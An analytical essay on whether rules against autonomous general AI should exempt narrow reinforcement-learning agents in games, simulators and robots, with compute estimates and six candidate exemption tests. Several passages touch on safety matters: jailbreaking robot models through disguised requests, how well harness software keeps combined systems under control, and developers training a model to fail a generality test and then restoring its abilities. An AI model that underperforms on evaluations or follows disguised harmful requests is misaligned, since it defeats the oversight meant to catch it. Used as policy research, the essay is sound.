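Evidence that general training helps robots goes back several years. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2, which started from a model trained on web images and text, succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked that background. Berman and colleagues see a similar trend in chat models with no robotics training. On their combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4 got 0.115 and the later Claude Mythos Preview got 0.389.

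There is much less evidence on whether robot training improves a general model at other work, and what exists points towards harm. The 2025 paper on ChatVLA, a vision-language-action model, found that training on robot data overwrote much of a model's ability to answer questions about images. Mixing ordinary pictures and text back into the training preserved most of that ability. Physical Intelligence found that when the training signal from a new action expert flowed back into the general model, it damaged what the model already knew, and robots followed instructions less well. The company now blocks that signal from reaching the general model.

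The loss occurs because robot recordings contain few different sentences and repeatedly show the same tables and grippers. Training only on these recordings does not reward a model for retaining other skills, such as describing a painting. Developers can limit the loss by mixing in other data, but that does not mean robot training improves the model's other abilities. Practice with physical objects might improve a model's spatial reasoning in engineering or design, but most published evaluations of these models measure only robot tasks and could easily miss such an effect.

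In the layered design, training the lower layer does not change the planner's weights, so nothing the controller learns can reach them. The third premise of the case for exemption, that skills stay in their domain, therefore holds fairly well for skills learned in robot training. But it fails for skills brought in from elsewhere, because a general model can use robots without learning from them.

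### Which layer a tool-only rule should reach

A warehouse robot might have three parts: a walking controller, a vision-language-action model that handles boxes, and a general model that decides which boxes to move and when the job is finished. The walking controller is clearly a tool when a person operates it with a joystick. If a general model replaces the person, that model chooses the goals, but the controller's weights and function stay the same.

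The planner is the part a tool-only regime is meant to cover. It is general before any exposure to the warehouse, and the robot lets it act in the physical world for long periods without supervision.

The controller's makers could face the objection that the controller is part of the danger, because the planner can't keep a humanoid standing without it but can walk one through a building with it. Berman and colleagues support the factual part of this objection, concluding that safety tests of a model on its own will understate what it can do with a competent controller. But restricting the training of controllers would achieve little, since trained walking policies are already widely available for most commercial four-legged robots. A regulator could instead cover the combined system by assessing the general model with the robots and controllers it will actually use. *Robot-Use Agents*, an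 essay hosted by MIT, says that any physical robot may soon be a tool that AI agents can use, which would make a list of dangerous robots pointless.

Vision-language-action models are the difficult case. Their outputs are narrow, only arm and hand movements, but they take instructions in ordinary language, come from general models and can attempt hundreds of tasks. Gemini Robotics 2.5, for instance, can serve food and pipette liquids. Someone who worries about AI replacing human work at large has reason to want the regime to cover a model that could do most manual jobs, even if it can't produce text. MIRI's proposed exemption for "robotics for specific tasks" would fit the walking controller much better than a vision-language-action model.

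A version that had lost its other abilities and could only sort brackets would be closer to a tool. Its developer could show this by testing it on other instructions and objects. Its origin is a good reason to ask for the test but is not enough to classify it, because training can remove abilities as well as add them.

### Injuries and weapons

A robot can hurt someone without being general. In 1979 a machine that fetched castings from storage racks killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. The machine had no learned policy. A jury later ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million.

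A falling humanoid and a racing drone in a crowd pose the same type of danger, and the harm depends mainly on weight, speed and closeness to people. A rule about autonomous general agents would miss these dangers, and a rule broad enough to include them would also have to cover lawnmowers and lifts. Product safety law already addresses these dangers by requiring guards, emergency stops and tests before sale. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour develops through machine learning. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by a badly trained controller could therefore claim against the company that made the controller as well as the company that built the robot.

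General models bring additional physical risks. Berman and colleagues let several of them steer a real four-legged robot around an office. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection in a glass door for the table it was supposed to find, and steered the robot towards the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin and judged it to be out of the way, but the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

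A model that takes instructions in language can also be manipulated into doing something dangerous. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as routine ones. A walking controller has no language input, so it can't be manipulated this way, although an operator can still steer the robot into someone. Product safety tests are harder to design for a robot that will attempt whatever a stranger asks than for a machine that repeats the same few motions.

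Weapons need even less generality. A drone that recognises one type of vehicle and flies into it combines an image classifier with a controller not much larger than Swift's. It is autonomous and lethal, but it would lack generality under Aguirre's scheme. The EU's AI Act excludes systems built exclusively for military use. International humanitarian law applies to the drone regardless of how it was trained. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether each new weapon would be lawful. A tool-only regime that exempts narrow agents would not cover such drones, so a government that wants to restrict them would have to use arms control and export rules.

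## How methods and finished parts pass from narrow agents to general ones

The algorithm that trained a walking controller can also train language models, and a language model can use the finished controller as a tool. Language models can also design the training of new controllers. Narrow work can help general agents in these ways even though the controller's weights never become part of a language model.

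### PPO, from simulated robots to language models

OpenAI published PPO in 2017, and the algorithm later trained ANYmal to walk. PPO's predecessor, TRPO, also came out of experiments on simulated robots in MuJoCo, described in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). TRPO limited how far each update could change the policy, but it was complicated and didn't work with some common network designs. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues wanted a simpler method that was equally reliable.

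For each action the agent took, let q be the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min(q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps q between the two limits. Suppose A is 1 and ε is 0.2. Making the action 20% more likely raises the value to 1.2. Making it 50% more likely also gives 1.2, so training gains nothing by going further.

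Schulman and colleagues chose this formula by comparing 11 variants and settings on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on updates, the average was −0.39, because one task scored far below random. They then tried PPO on 49 Atari games. It did best over all of training in 30 of them, though an older and more complicated algorithm had the highest final score in 28.

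Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied PPO to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. They used existing PPO software and kept many of its default settings. An action was now the choice of the next token, and an episode was a short piece of text. Three things had to change:

- The policy started from a pretrained model, because a network with random weights would almost never write anything worth rewarding.
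- The reward came from people. No program could reliably score whether a passage was vivid, so people picked the best of four passages, and a second network learned to predict their choices. Researchers had previously used this method on games and simulated robots, including the arm that only appeared to grasp a ball.
- The reward included a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = s − β·log(π/ρ)

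Here s is the predicted human score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could write incoherent text that happened to score well.

People preferred passages from the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's at least 86% of the time. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same combination of human comparisons and PPO. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a variant of PPO that drops the critic. Part of the method for training these language models came from work on simulated walkers, but the models did not reuse anything the walkers had learned.

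### AlphaZero's search in mathematics

DeepMind's AlphaProof proves theorems by a method adapted from AlphaZero. Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser and David Silver worked on both systems.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat a proof as a one-player game. The position is the current state of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A move is a short command that advances the proof, and each move subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. Their system, AlphaProof, keeps AlphaZero's combination of a network and a tree search and also learns from its own attempts, but most other things had to change.

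| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on steps from human proofs |
| Starting positions | one for each game | about 80 million problems |
| Possible moves | a fixed list | any text the network writes, so the search tries a sample |
| Structure of the search | one line of play at a time | a step can split the goal into several parts, all of which need a proof |

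Supplying starting positions took more compute than any other change. Self-play in chess produces endless new positions from one opening position, but mathematics has no such starting point. A version of Google's Gemini therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways. This took about 100,000 chip-days, compared with 80,000 for the main RL run.

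At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of further training on each. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and the combined score reached the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof only writes formal proofs, so it is not a general agent, but it shows that a method from board games can work with a pretrained language network. DeepMind also used the method in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), which turned the search for better sorting programs into a single-player game.

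### A learning rule discovered in games

People worked out PPO's formula by hand, but DeepMind has also had some success at making a computer find the learning rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that was found using only toy environments and could then train agents to play Atari games moderately well. A much stronger rule, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in October 2025, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) explains how it was found.

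The learning rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent's weights should change. At first the rule's weights are random, so its updates are useless. Many agents then learn with it at the same time, each in its own game, and a program adjusts the rule to improve their performance. When this process ends, the rule can train new agents.

The team discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. It also worked in two collections of games that the team had not used to discover it, and whose images and controls were very different. A second version, Disco103, added those collections to the discovery process. The team tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rule improved as the discovery process included more games and a wider variety of them.

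The DiscoRL rule needed no changes for the new games, although each agent still had to learn its own game. The trained weights that carried over from one set of games to another therefore encode a method of learning rather than skill at a particular game. All the test environments were games or similar virtual worlds, so the results don't show that DiscoRL can train a language model.

Finding such a rule takes far more computation than using one. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts the experience used to find Disco57 at about 34 billion steps, and follows the same procedure with 225 million steps in simpler environments. DeepMind has released Disco103 and its code for anyone to use. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests it on agents that have to cooperate.

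### Narrow policies as tools

A language model that plays chess badly can send the position to Stockfish and repeat the answer. It then plays as well as Stockfish without having learned anything about chess.

Robotics has more informative cases, because both parts contribute. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, survey systems in which general models write programs for robots or call trained robot policies. One of the clearest comparisons they report used the same 60 test episodes throughout:

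| Who controlled the arm | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, moving the gripper directly | 21 |
| A vision-language-action model alone | 32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, by writing code | 40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's code, with the vision-language-action model doing the grasping | 51 |

The combination performed much better than each part alone. A vision-language-action model is broader than a walking controller, but here it served only as a grasping tool.

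In another system, Harness VLA, a general model used a vision-language-action model with fixed weights as a tool, and the success rate on a set of altered household tasks rose from 50.0% to 82.4%. But a different general model that wrote all its own control code reached 87.0% on the same tasks. On a third benchmark, calling a trained policy raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 46.7% to as much as 56.0%, but the best trained policy reached 55.3% alone. The benefit of a narrow part therefore depends heavily on how good the general model already is, and a ban on narrow parts would not always hold back a strong general model.

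Parts can also fail when used in sequence. In one study, a picking skill worked 96.5% of the time when tested alone. Ten equally reliable skills run in a row would all succeed about 70% of the time (0.965¹⁰). But when an agent chained its skills into longer household tasks, it completed 19.5% of the planned steps on average. A major cause was that one skill often left objects in positions the next had not been trained to handle.

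### Whether combined systems stay controllable

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre presents combined systems as a way to get much of the benefit of general AI safely. Several components, some AI and some ordinary software, would work together in ways people can monitor. People might not understand how a given component works internally, but none would be close to human-level general AI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. People would stay closely involved and would not leave important decisions to the AI.

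AlphaProof's Olympiad entry comes close to this description. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Lean checked the final proofs. People chose the goal, and a wrong guess from Gemini could do little more than waste computing time.

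The main objection is that in many combined systems the general part determines what the tool is used for. In the robot systems above, for example, the general model chooses the steps. A grasping policy picks up a medicine bottle the same way whether the planner's goal is to deliver the medicine or throw it away. Testing the policy measures how reliably it grasps, but not what the planner will direct it to grasp. CICERO avoids this problem because its narrow planner, not its language model, chooses the moves.

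Aguirre's conditions rule out the kind of system the objection describes, since they don't allow the AI to make the key decisions, but developers are building such systems anyway. It is also doubtful whether a model like GPT-6 Astra satisfies the condition that no component be close to human-level general AI.

Some evidence suggests that the software connecting a system's parts can enforce limits. Li, Luo and colleagues describe SafeHarness, which adds explicit safety constraints to a robot system. The system with SafeHarness left obstacles undisturbed in 91.9% of test episodes, compared with 17.1% for a vision-language-action model alone. General agents with the same skills but no harness disturbed obstacles in 56–66% of episodes. This supports Aguirre's view that structure matters. However, a program can check whether an arm is about to hit a vase fairly easily, while checking whether a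 series of ordinary requests adds up to something harmful is much harder.

### Language models that design the training

Rudin and colleagues had to adjust ANYmal's reward weights by hand, and most RL researchers work in a similar way. Eureka gave this job to GPT-4. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set it up as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot and its surroundings. It then writes 16 reward functions.
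2. A program uses each one to train a policy with PPO in Isaac Gym, and scores the policy by a separate measure of success that people have supplied.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
4. The process runs for five rounds, and the team repeated the whole search five times for each task.

Eureka used GPT-4 to write up to 400 reward functions per task, across 29 simulated environments and ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by experts in 24 of the environments (83%), with an average improvement of 52%, even though the PPO settings suited the experts' rewards. When GPT-4 was given only the final success measure, without the record of each reward term, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

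Many of Eureka's rewards bore little resemblance to the experts', and a few tended to go up when the experts' went down, yet produced better policies. Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then to follow a sequence of them. A policy trained on the full sequence from the start could not complete a single spin.

Later systems give the language model more of the work. Eureka's model received only numbers, whereas the model in *RDA* (2026) examines the policy's behaviour and diagnoses what went wrong. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra designs a target movement and a reward, trains a policy, reviews the result and revises the movement or the reward. People rated the resulting behaviour at 3.97 on average, against 2.10 for a method modelled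 on Eureka, although the GPT-6 Astra system used at most three training runs per task. GPT-6 Astra also designed a small gorilla robot. The design passed 15 of 23 engineering checks, people corrected the remaining faults, and the trained policies ran on the finished robot.

ELEVATE, another system in the survey by Li, Luo and colleagues, combines tool-making with tool use. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 directs a four-legged robot with an arm. When its programs keep failing because the robot lacks a physical skill, the agent writes a reward, a training schedule and a test of success. It then trains a new controller in simulation, with training templates that ELEVATE supplies, and adds the controller to the program. On five tasks that needed more reach than the original controller allowed, ELEVATE succeeded at least 98.4% of the time, while agents limited to a fixed set of controllers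 failed, though the comparison did not equalise computing power. On a physical robot, the new controllers and programs worked in 34 of 40 trials across two tasks.

Some tool-making involves no training. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a general model writes a robot's control code directly, watches one attempt and rewrites the code. This is faster than Eureka's approach but does worse on tasks that benefit from large amounts of RL.

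### What a rule on single training runs would miss

Each of PPO's 231 test runs on simulated robots trained a network with a few thousand weights for a million steps. Even by a generous estimate, one run took less than 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one graphics card can do in about a second. By the same estimate, all 231 runs together used less than 1/400,000 of the compute that would trigger monitoring under MIRI's draft agreement. An inspector in 2017 would have seen small simulated walkers and had little reason to connect them with language models.

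Stopping a method from spreading would therefore mean restricting research or publication, as MIRI's draft does for some AI research.

Combining a finished language model with a finished robot policy needs no training run, so a regulator would have to examine deployment, specifically which tools the general model can call and who approves its decisions. ELEVATE does include a training run that a regulator could inspect, but that run produces only a narrow controller, not the general model that decided to train it.

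### Would researchers have found these methods anyway?

Supporters of an exemption can reply that the methods would have appeared without games and simulators. PPO changed only a few lines of code in earlier algorithms. Ziegler and colleagues cite researchers who had applied RL to translation and summarisation since 2015, and another team that was training a summariser on human judgments at the same time. Hubert and colleagues cite earlier theorem provers that combined language models with tree search.

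The reply is convincing for most individual methods, but less so for the field as a whole. PPO's closest relatives, TRPO and the concurrent work in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), also came from simulated robots. *Emergence* chose PPO partly because it suited training spread across many machines. Comparing 11 versions of an algorithm also cost far less in simulators than it would have with large language models. Without simulators, RL for language models would probably have arrived later, though nobody can say by how much.

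Restricting reinforcement learning in games, physics simulators and robotics would achieve less now than in 2017. PPO, AlphaZero's method and Disco103 are public, and developers can test new algorithms directly on language models, as DeepSeek did with its variant of PPO. Training another robot dog with a published algorithm therefore adds almost nothing to what general agents can use. Large-scale discovery of new learning rules is more concerning, because DiscoRL improved as its developers added games.

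## Rules that could separate exempt from covered training

A regulator who wants to exempt some of this training and cover the rest needs a rule that an inspector can apply. Six candidates would each exempt training on a different ground:

1. **Domain:** it takes place in a game, in a simulator or on a robot.
2. **Interface:** the system's observations and actions fit only one setting.
3. **Origin:** the system starts from scratch and learns only from its own task.
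4. **Computation:** the training stays below a set number of FLOP.
5. **Test:** the trained system fails a test of general ability.
6. **Purpose:** the developer declares a narrow purpose.

Six systems serve as test cases. The Go player is AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by self-play. The walking robot is ANYmal, whose controller trained in simulation. CICERO plays Diplomacy, and SIMA 2 is the Gemini-based agent that plays many video games. The laundry robot runs Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model. The last is Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that researchers trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game.

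Since a tool-only regime targets autonomous general agents, a good rule should exempt the Go player and the walking robot and cover SIMA 2. There is also a good case for covering the laundry model, because similar models can attempt many manual jobs. The other two are debatable. CICERO has a single job, but it involves persuading people. Qwen3-4B is general, but training on games improved it about as much as ordinary reasoning practice would.

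| Exempt if | Go player | Walking robot | CICERO | SIMA 2 | Laundry model | Qwen3-4B on simple games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the domain is games, simulators or robots | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| the interface is narrow | exempt | exempt | covered | covered | exempt by its outputs, covered by its inputs | covered |
| training began from scratch | exempt | exempt | covered | covered | covered | covered |
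| all training so far is below 10²² FLOP | depends on what counts | exempt | probably exempt | almost certainly covered | covered | covered |
| it fails a general test | exempt | exempt | probably exempt | covered | depends on the test | depends on the pass mark |
| the declared purpose is narrow | arguably covered | exempt | exempt | covered | covered | covered |

### Exempting a domain by name

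The domain rule exempts all six systems, so it doesn't distinguish between them. An inspector could apply it by looking at the environment, but that wouldn't show whether the agent is a small controller or a version of Gemini.

Exempting "simulators" would create an even bigger loophole than exempting "games". Engineers use the word for any program that imitates another system, including a virtual computer with a working browser and inbox. A company that trains an office agent on thousands of virtual desktops could truthfully say it trains in simulation, without adding a story or a score to make the work look like a game.

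The rule would also cover some harmless training. A controller that learns to cool a building from the building's past records uses no game, simulator or robot, but it is as narrow as the walking controller. AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, would be exempt only because DeepMind set up the search as a single-player game.

### Exempting a narrow interface

To apply the interface rule, an inspector would read the specification of the system's inputs and outputs, which exists before training starts. AlphaGo Zero can only choose a point on the board or pass, and the walking controller can only set twelve joints. CICERO and Qwen3-4B write free text, and SIMA 2 uses a keyboard and mouse.

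The laundry model is exempt if judged by its outputs, which are only arm movements, but covered if judged by its inputs, because its owner can give it written instructions for many different jobs. A rule based only on outputs would exempt a robot model that could do most manual work. The inspector therefore needs to check both what people can ask the system to do and what its actions can bring about.

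This rule would wrongly cover a network that learns a single racing game from scratch, just because it uses the screen and keyboard. A developer could also evade the rule by narrowing a general model's interface during training and widening it afterwards. For example, the developer could block every output of a language model except legal Go moves, call the result a Go program, and remove the block after training. The training would have changed the same weights that the model uses to write essays. The developer would probably gain less from training this way, because a model that can output only moves can't write out its reasoning, and written reasoning is probably what carries over from games to mathematics. An inspector could prevent this evasion by judging the network's interface with any blocks removed.

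### Exempting training from scratch

The origin rule gives the clearest split. It exempts the Go player and the walking robot and covers the four systems built on general models.

An inspector can also check whether training began from random weights. These weights come from a number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. If the developer records the seed, the inspector can recreate the starting weights, repeat the first few updates and compare the result with a saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences. The inspector would also have to check that all the training data came from the task itself.

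The "from scratch" condition needs careful wording. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, first learned by imitating recorded human games (Google DeepMind, 2019), then improved through RL. If "from scratch" meant "without human data", the rule would cover AlphaStar, even though its human data came only from StarCraft.

A rule that exempted only systems trained entirely from random weights would also cover many ordinary robots. A picking arm may use a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, which doesn't make it a general agent. A better test is whether any part of the system started from a general model. That test would cover CICERO, although its language model was small even for 2022.

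The rule's main weakness is that it exempts every agent trained from scratch, however broad its abilities. DeepMind's XLand agents, for example, started from random weights and learned to handle unfamiliar games.

Developers could also get around the rule by having a general model play a game while writing out its reasoning, recording millions of these games, and training a new network to imitate them. The new network would start from random weights and see only data from the game, but it would learn to write the general model's reasoning. The rule should therefore treat text written by a general model as general data. It need not treat every contribution from a general model this way. In the Eureka experiments, GPT-4 wrote the reward functions, but the controllers trained with them could not read or write language.

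### Exempting small amounts of computation

Computation appeals to regulators because they can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 essay, predicts that policymakers will choose it for this reason if nobody offers them a better definition. It also predicts that company lawyers will then find ways around it. The essay cites nuclear treaties, which set exact limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. But some bombs can't be made without plutonium, whereas computation is only loosely related to how general a system is.

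The walking robot's total can be estimated from its network and the number of samples it learned from. Rudin and colleagues don't give the network's size, but Makoviychuk and colleagues used hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units for the same terrain task. With 156 inputs and 12 outputs, the number of weights is

156 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 12 = 245,248

PPO also trains a critic. If the critic has the same hidden layers and a single output, it adds 243,840 weights, for a total of about 489,000.

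Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, counts two operations per weight each time a network processes a sample. Learning from the sample takes three times as many, because the program also calculates how to adjust each weight. The robots produced 98,304 samples for each of 1,500 updates, or about 147 million in all, and training used each sample five times.

Learning: 489,000 × 6 × 5 × 147 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁵

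Choosing actions: 489,000 × 2 × 147 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴

The total is about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. It leaves out the simulator, which took four physics steps for every action and was the slowest part of each step. It also leaves out a small network that imitated the robot's motors. The graphics card could have done only about 10¹⁷ operations in 20 minutes, so including everything would raise the estimate at most about fiftyfold.

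The next table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for other systems and with three legal thresholds: 10²² (monitoring in MIRI's draft agreement), 10²³ (the EU's indicator of a general-purpose model) and 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban).

| System | Training FLOP | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | none |
| Swift, the racing drone | 5.3 × 10¹⁶ | none |
| AlphaGo Zero | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | none |
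| Gato | 4.0 × 10²¹ | none |
| DeepMind's first XLand agent | 2.4 × 10²² | 10²² |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10²² | 10²² |
| AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²² and 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10²² and 10²³ |

The walking robot would need more than four million times as much computation to reach the lowest threshold. Among the larger systems, the amount of computation is a poor guide to how general a system is. Gato, which learned 604 tasks, falls below 10²², while OpenAI Five, which plays only the video game Dota 2, is above it. If the rule applied to all AI training and not just RL, it would also cover some scientific tools. Epoch AI puts the weather-forecasting models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather at 2.1 × 10²² and 4.0 × 10²².

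### What to count

The estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute depends heavily on what the inspector counts. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a 2024 Epoch AI report by Rahman, Owen and You, put it above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's current figure is more than 150 times lower.

The published details of the training suggest why. The largest version of the network had about 79 layers, each of which applied 256 filters to all 361 points of the board. Evaluating one position took about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. DeepMind updated the weights 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time:

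3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰

This matches Epoch AI's current figure, which therefore seems to leave out the practice games. There were 29 million of those. With about 200 moves per game and 1,600 evaluations per move, they required

29 million × 200 × 1,600 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3 × 10²³

AlphaGo Zero's training is well below the monitoring threshold if only the weight updates count, but about 30 times above it if the practice games count too. For the walking robot, counting practice or leaving it out changes the total by only 6%, because its policy runs once per action and doesn't search ahead.

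Swift's estimate seems to use another method. The drone's network was less than a tenth the size of the walking robot's, but its estimate is 23 times higher. Epoch AI probably worked from the hardware and the training time, which would also count the simulator's computation. A regulator would have to specify one method. Otherwise, a developer could choose whichever gave the lowest figure.

Estimates by outsiders are also uncertain. Epoch AI treats its most reliable figures as accurate to within a factor of three, so AlphaStar could fall on either side of 10²³. An older estimate, in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, is 2.0 × 10²³, based on 12 agents with 44 days of chip time each. An inspector with access to the developer's exact records could avoid most of this uncertainty.

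### Adding a short game run to a large model

Game training usually adds very little to the computation already spent on a general model. Qwen3-4B has about four billion weights and learned from about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 4 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³

One of the game experiments, *STRATAGEM*, used at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on top of that, or less than one part in 28,000. This training is far below every threshold if each run counts separately. If the total counts, the model was already above 10²² and 10²³, and just below 10²⁴, before the game training began. The eight-billion-weight version of the same model totals about 1.7 × 10²⁴, so a cumulative version of MIRI's ban would let a researcher teach tic-tac-toe to the smaller model, with monitoring, but not to the larger one.

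Counting runs separately would be worse, because a developer could train a powerful model in a hundred stages, each just below the limit. Epoch AI's database includes the compute used to pretrain base models in a system's total, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk also uses cumulative training compute.

A cumulative total has the opposite problem, since it barely reflects what the new training does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the EU's one-third rule for modified models, under which a company would have to add about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP to Qwen3-4B before it took on a provider's duties. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used in *STRATAGEM*. A regulator could use the total to decide whether a model is covered, then examine the content of the new training, whatever its size.

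The thresholds also become outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP could in four years match what takes 10²⁴ today. The paper proposes restricting research partly to slow this trend. More systems also cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

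### Exempting systems that fail a general test

The lawyer's essay argues for defining danger by specific abilities instead, such as copying oneself to other computers or acquiring resources. A test of these abilities comes closest to measuring what the regime is meant to prevent, and it easily exempts the Go player and the walking robot, which cannot attempt most of the questions.

Whether a model is covered can depend heavily on the choice of test. The laundry model would fail a written exam because it can't write, but it might do well on unfamiliar household jobs. Qwen3-4B scored 34% on a set of reasoning tests before self-play training on games and 44.5% after, so with a pass mark of 40%, the training would have moved it from exempt to covered.

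Results also depend on how the examiner presents the test. In one case, changing the prompt greatly raised an untrained model's success at online shopping. A developer seeking an exemption could exploit this by choosing a format the model handles badly. They could also train the model to fail outside its game, obtain the exemption, and restore the lost abilities with a little more training. An inspector would have to test the model in several formats and after some further training before accepting a failure as real.

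The most serious problem is timing, because a regulator can't test a system before it exists. But if training starts from an existing model, the regulator can test that model first. SIMA 2, for example, would be covered if the model it started from did well on the test before any game training. The regulator would have to wait until after training only for systems trained from scratch.

The EU uses judgments about a model's generality mainly for exceptions. The European Commission recognises that some models above its threshold lack significant generality and that some below it are general. Regulators therefore don't have to test every small system, but they could miss an unexpectedly capable one.

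### Exempting a declared purpose

A purpose rule would, oddly, cover some game-playing programs. When it announced AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind (2017) mentioned changes that "make it more general" as well as stronger. In its 2019 account of AlphaStar, the company said it hoped the program's design would help with translation and language modelling. Under a strict reading of the rule, both projects had a general purpose, even though each agent could play only one game.

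A rule based on a developer's stated purpose would put candid developers at a disadvantage. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B on simple games wrote that they wanted to improve its reasoning, so the rule would cover their training. A company that did the same training but described it as "research on tic-tac-toe" would be exempt. To prevent this, inspectors would have to look for other evidence of purpose, such as internal messages and the tests the developer ran. For example, a team that tests its tic-tac-toe model on competition mathematics is probably trying to improve the model's general reasoning.

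Even an honest declaration describes only what the developer intends now. The developer or someone else may later use the finished weights for another purpose.

A declaration is more useful as a supplement to another rule. If a developer must state in writing that no part of a system came from a general model, a false statement can be an offence in itself, which gives the regulator something to enforce when the original training records are missing.

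### The cost of covering everything

Covering all RL would avoid these difficulties. Nobody could escape the regime by relabelling their work, and it would also cover large searches for new training methods, such as DiscoRL, which produce only narrow agents. But it would mainly burden people whose work poses little of the danger the regime is meant to prevent.

The equipment is cheap and widespread. MuJoCo and Isaac Lab are free to download. Rudin and colleagues report that training 4,096 simulated robots without a visual display takes about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount many gaming computers have. Enforcing rules against private individuals would mean monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues, who favour far stricter controls on AI than any now in force, doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

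Their draft instead requires monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Nearly all university robotics falls below this limit. A rule without such a limit would in practice apply mostly to people who publish their work or ask for permission.

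Requiring a licence for every training run would burden universities most. To find the best number of simulated robots, Rudin and colleagues compared three batch sizes across a range of robot numbers, with five runs for each combination. That comparison alone would have required dozens of licences. Students and hobbyists also learn by rebuilding older systems. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, Jang shows how to build AlphaGo from scratch with modern AI tools.

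Industry and science also use narrow RL. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in simulation for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines extremely hot plasma with magnetic fields. On the real machine, it adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second to keep the plasma in the required shape. Such control may one day help make fusion power practical. Other RL controllers have steered high-altitude balloons by moving them up or down into favourable winds. A blanket rule would cover both the plasma controller and the walking robot, though neither can write an email.

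Safety research would suffer too. Researchers learned much of what they know about reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation from cheap experiments on narrow agents, such as the boat race and CoinRun. The attacks that exposed serious weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, also required training a new agent by RL.

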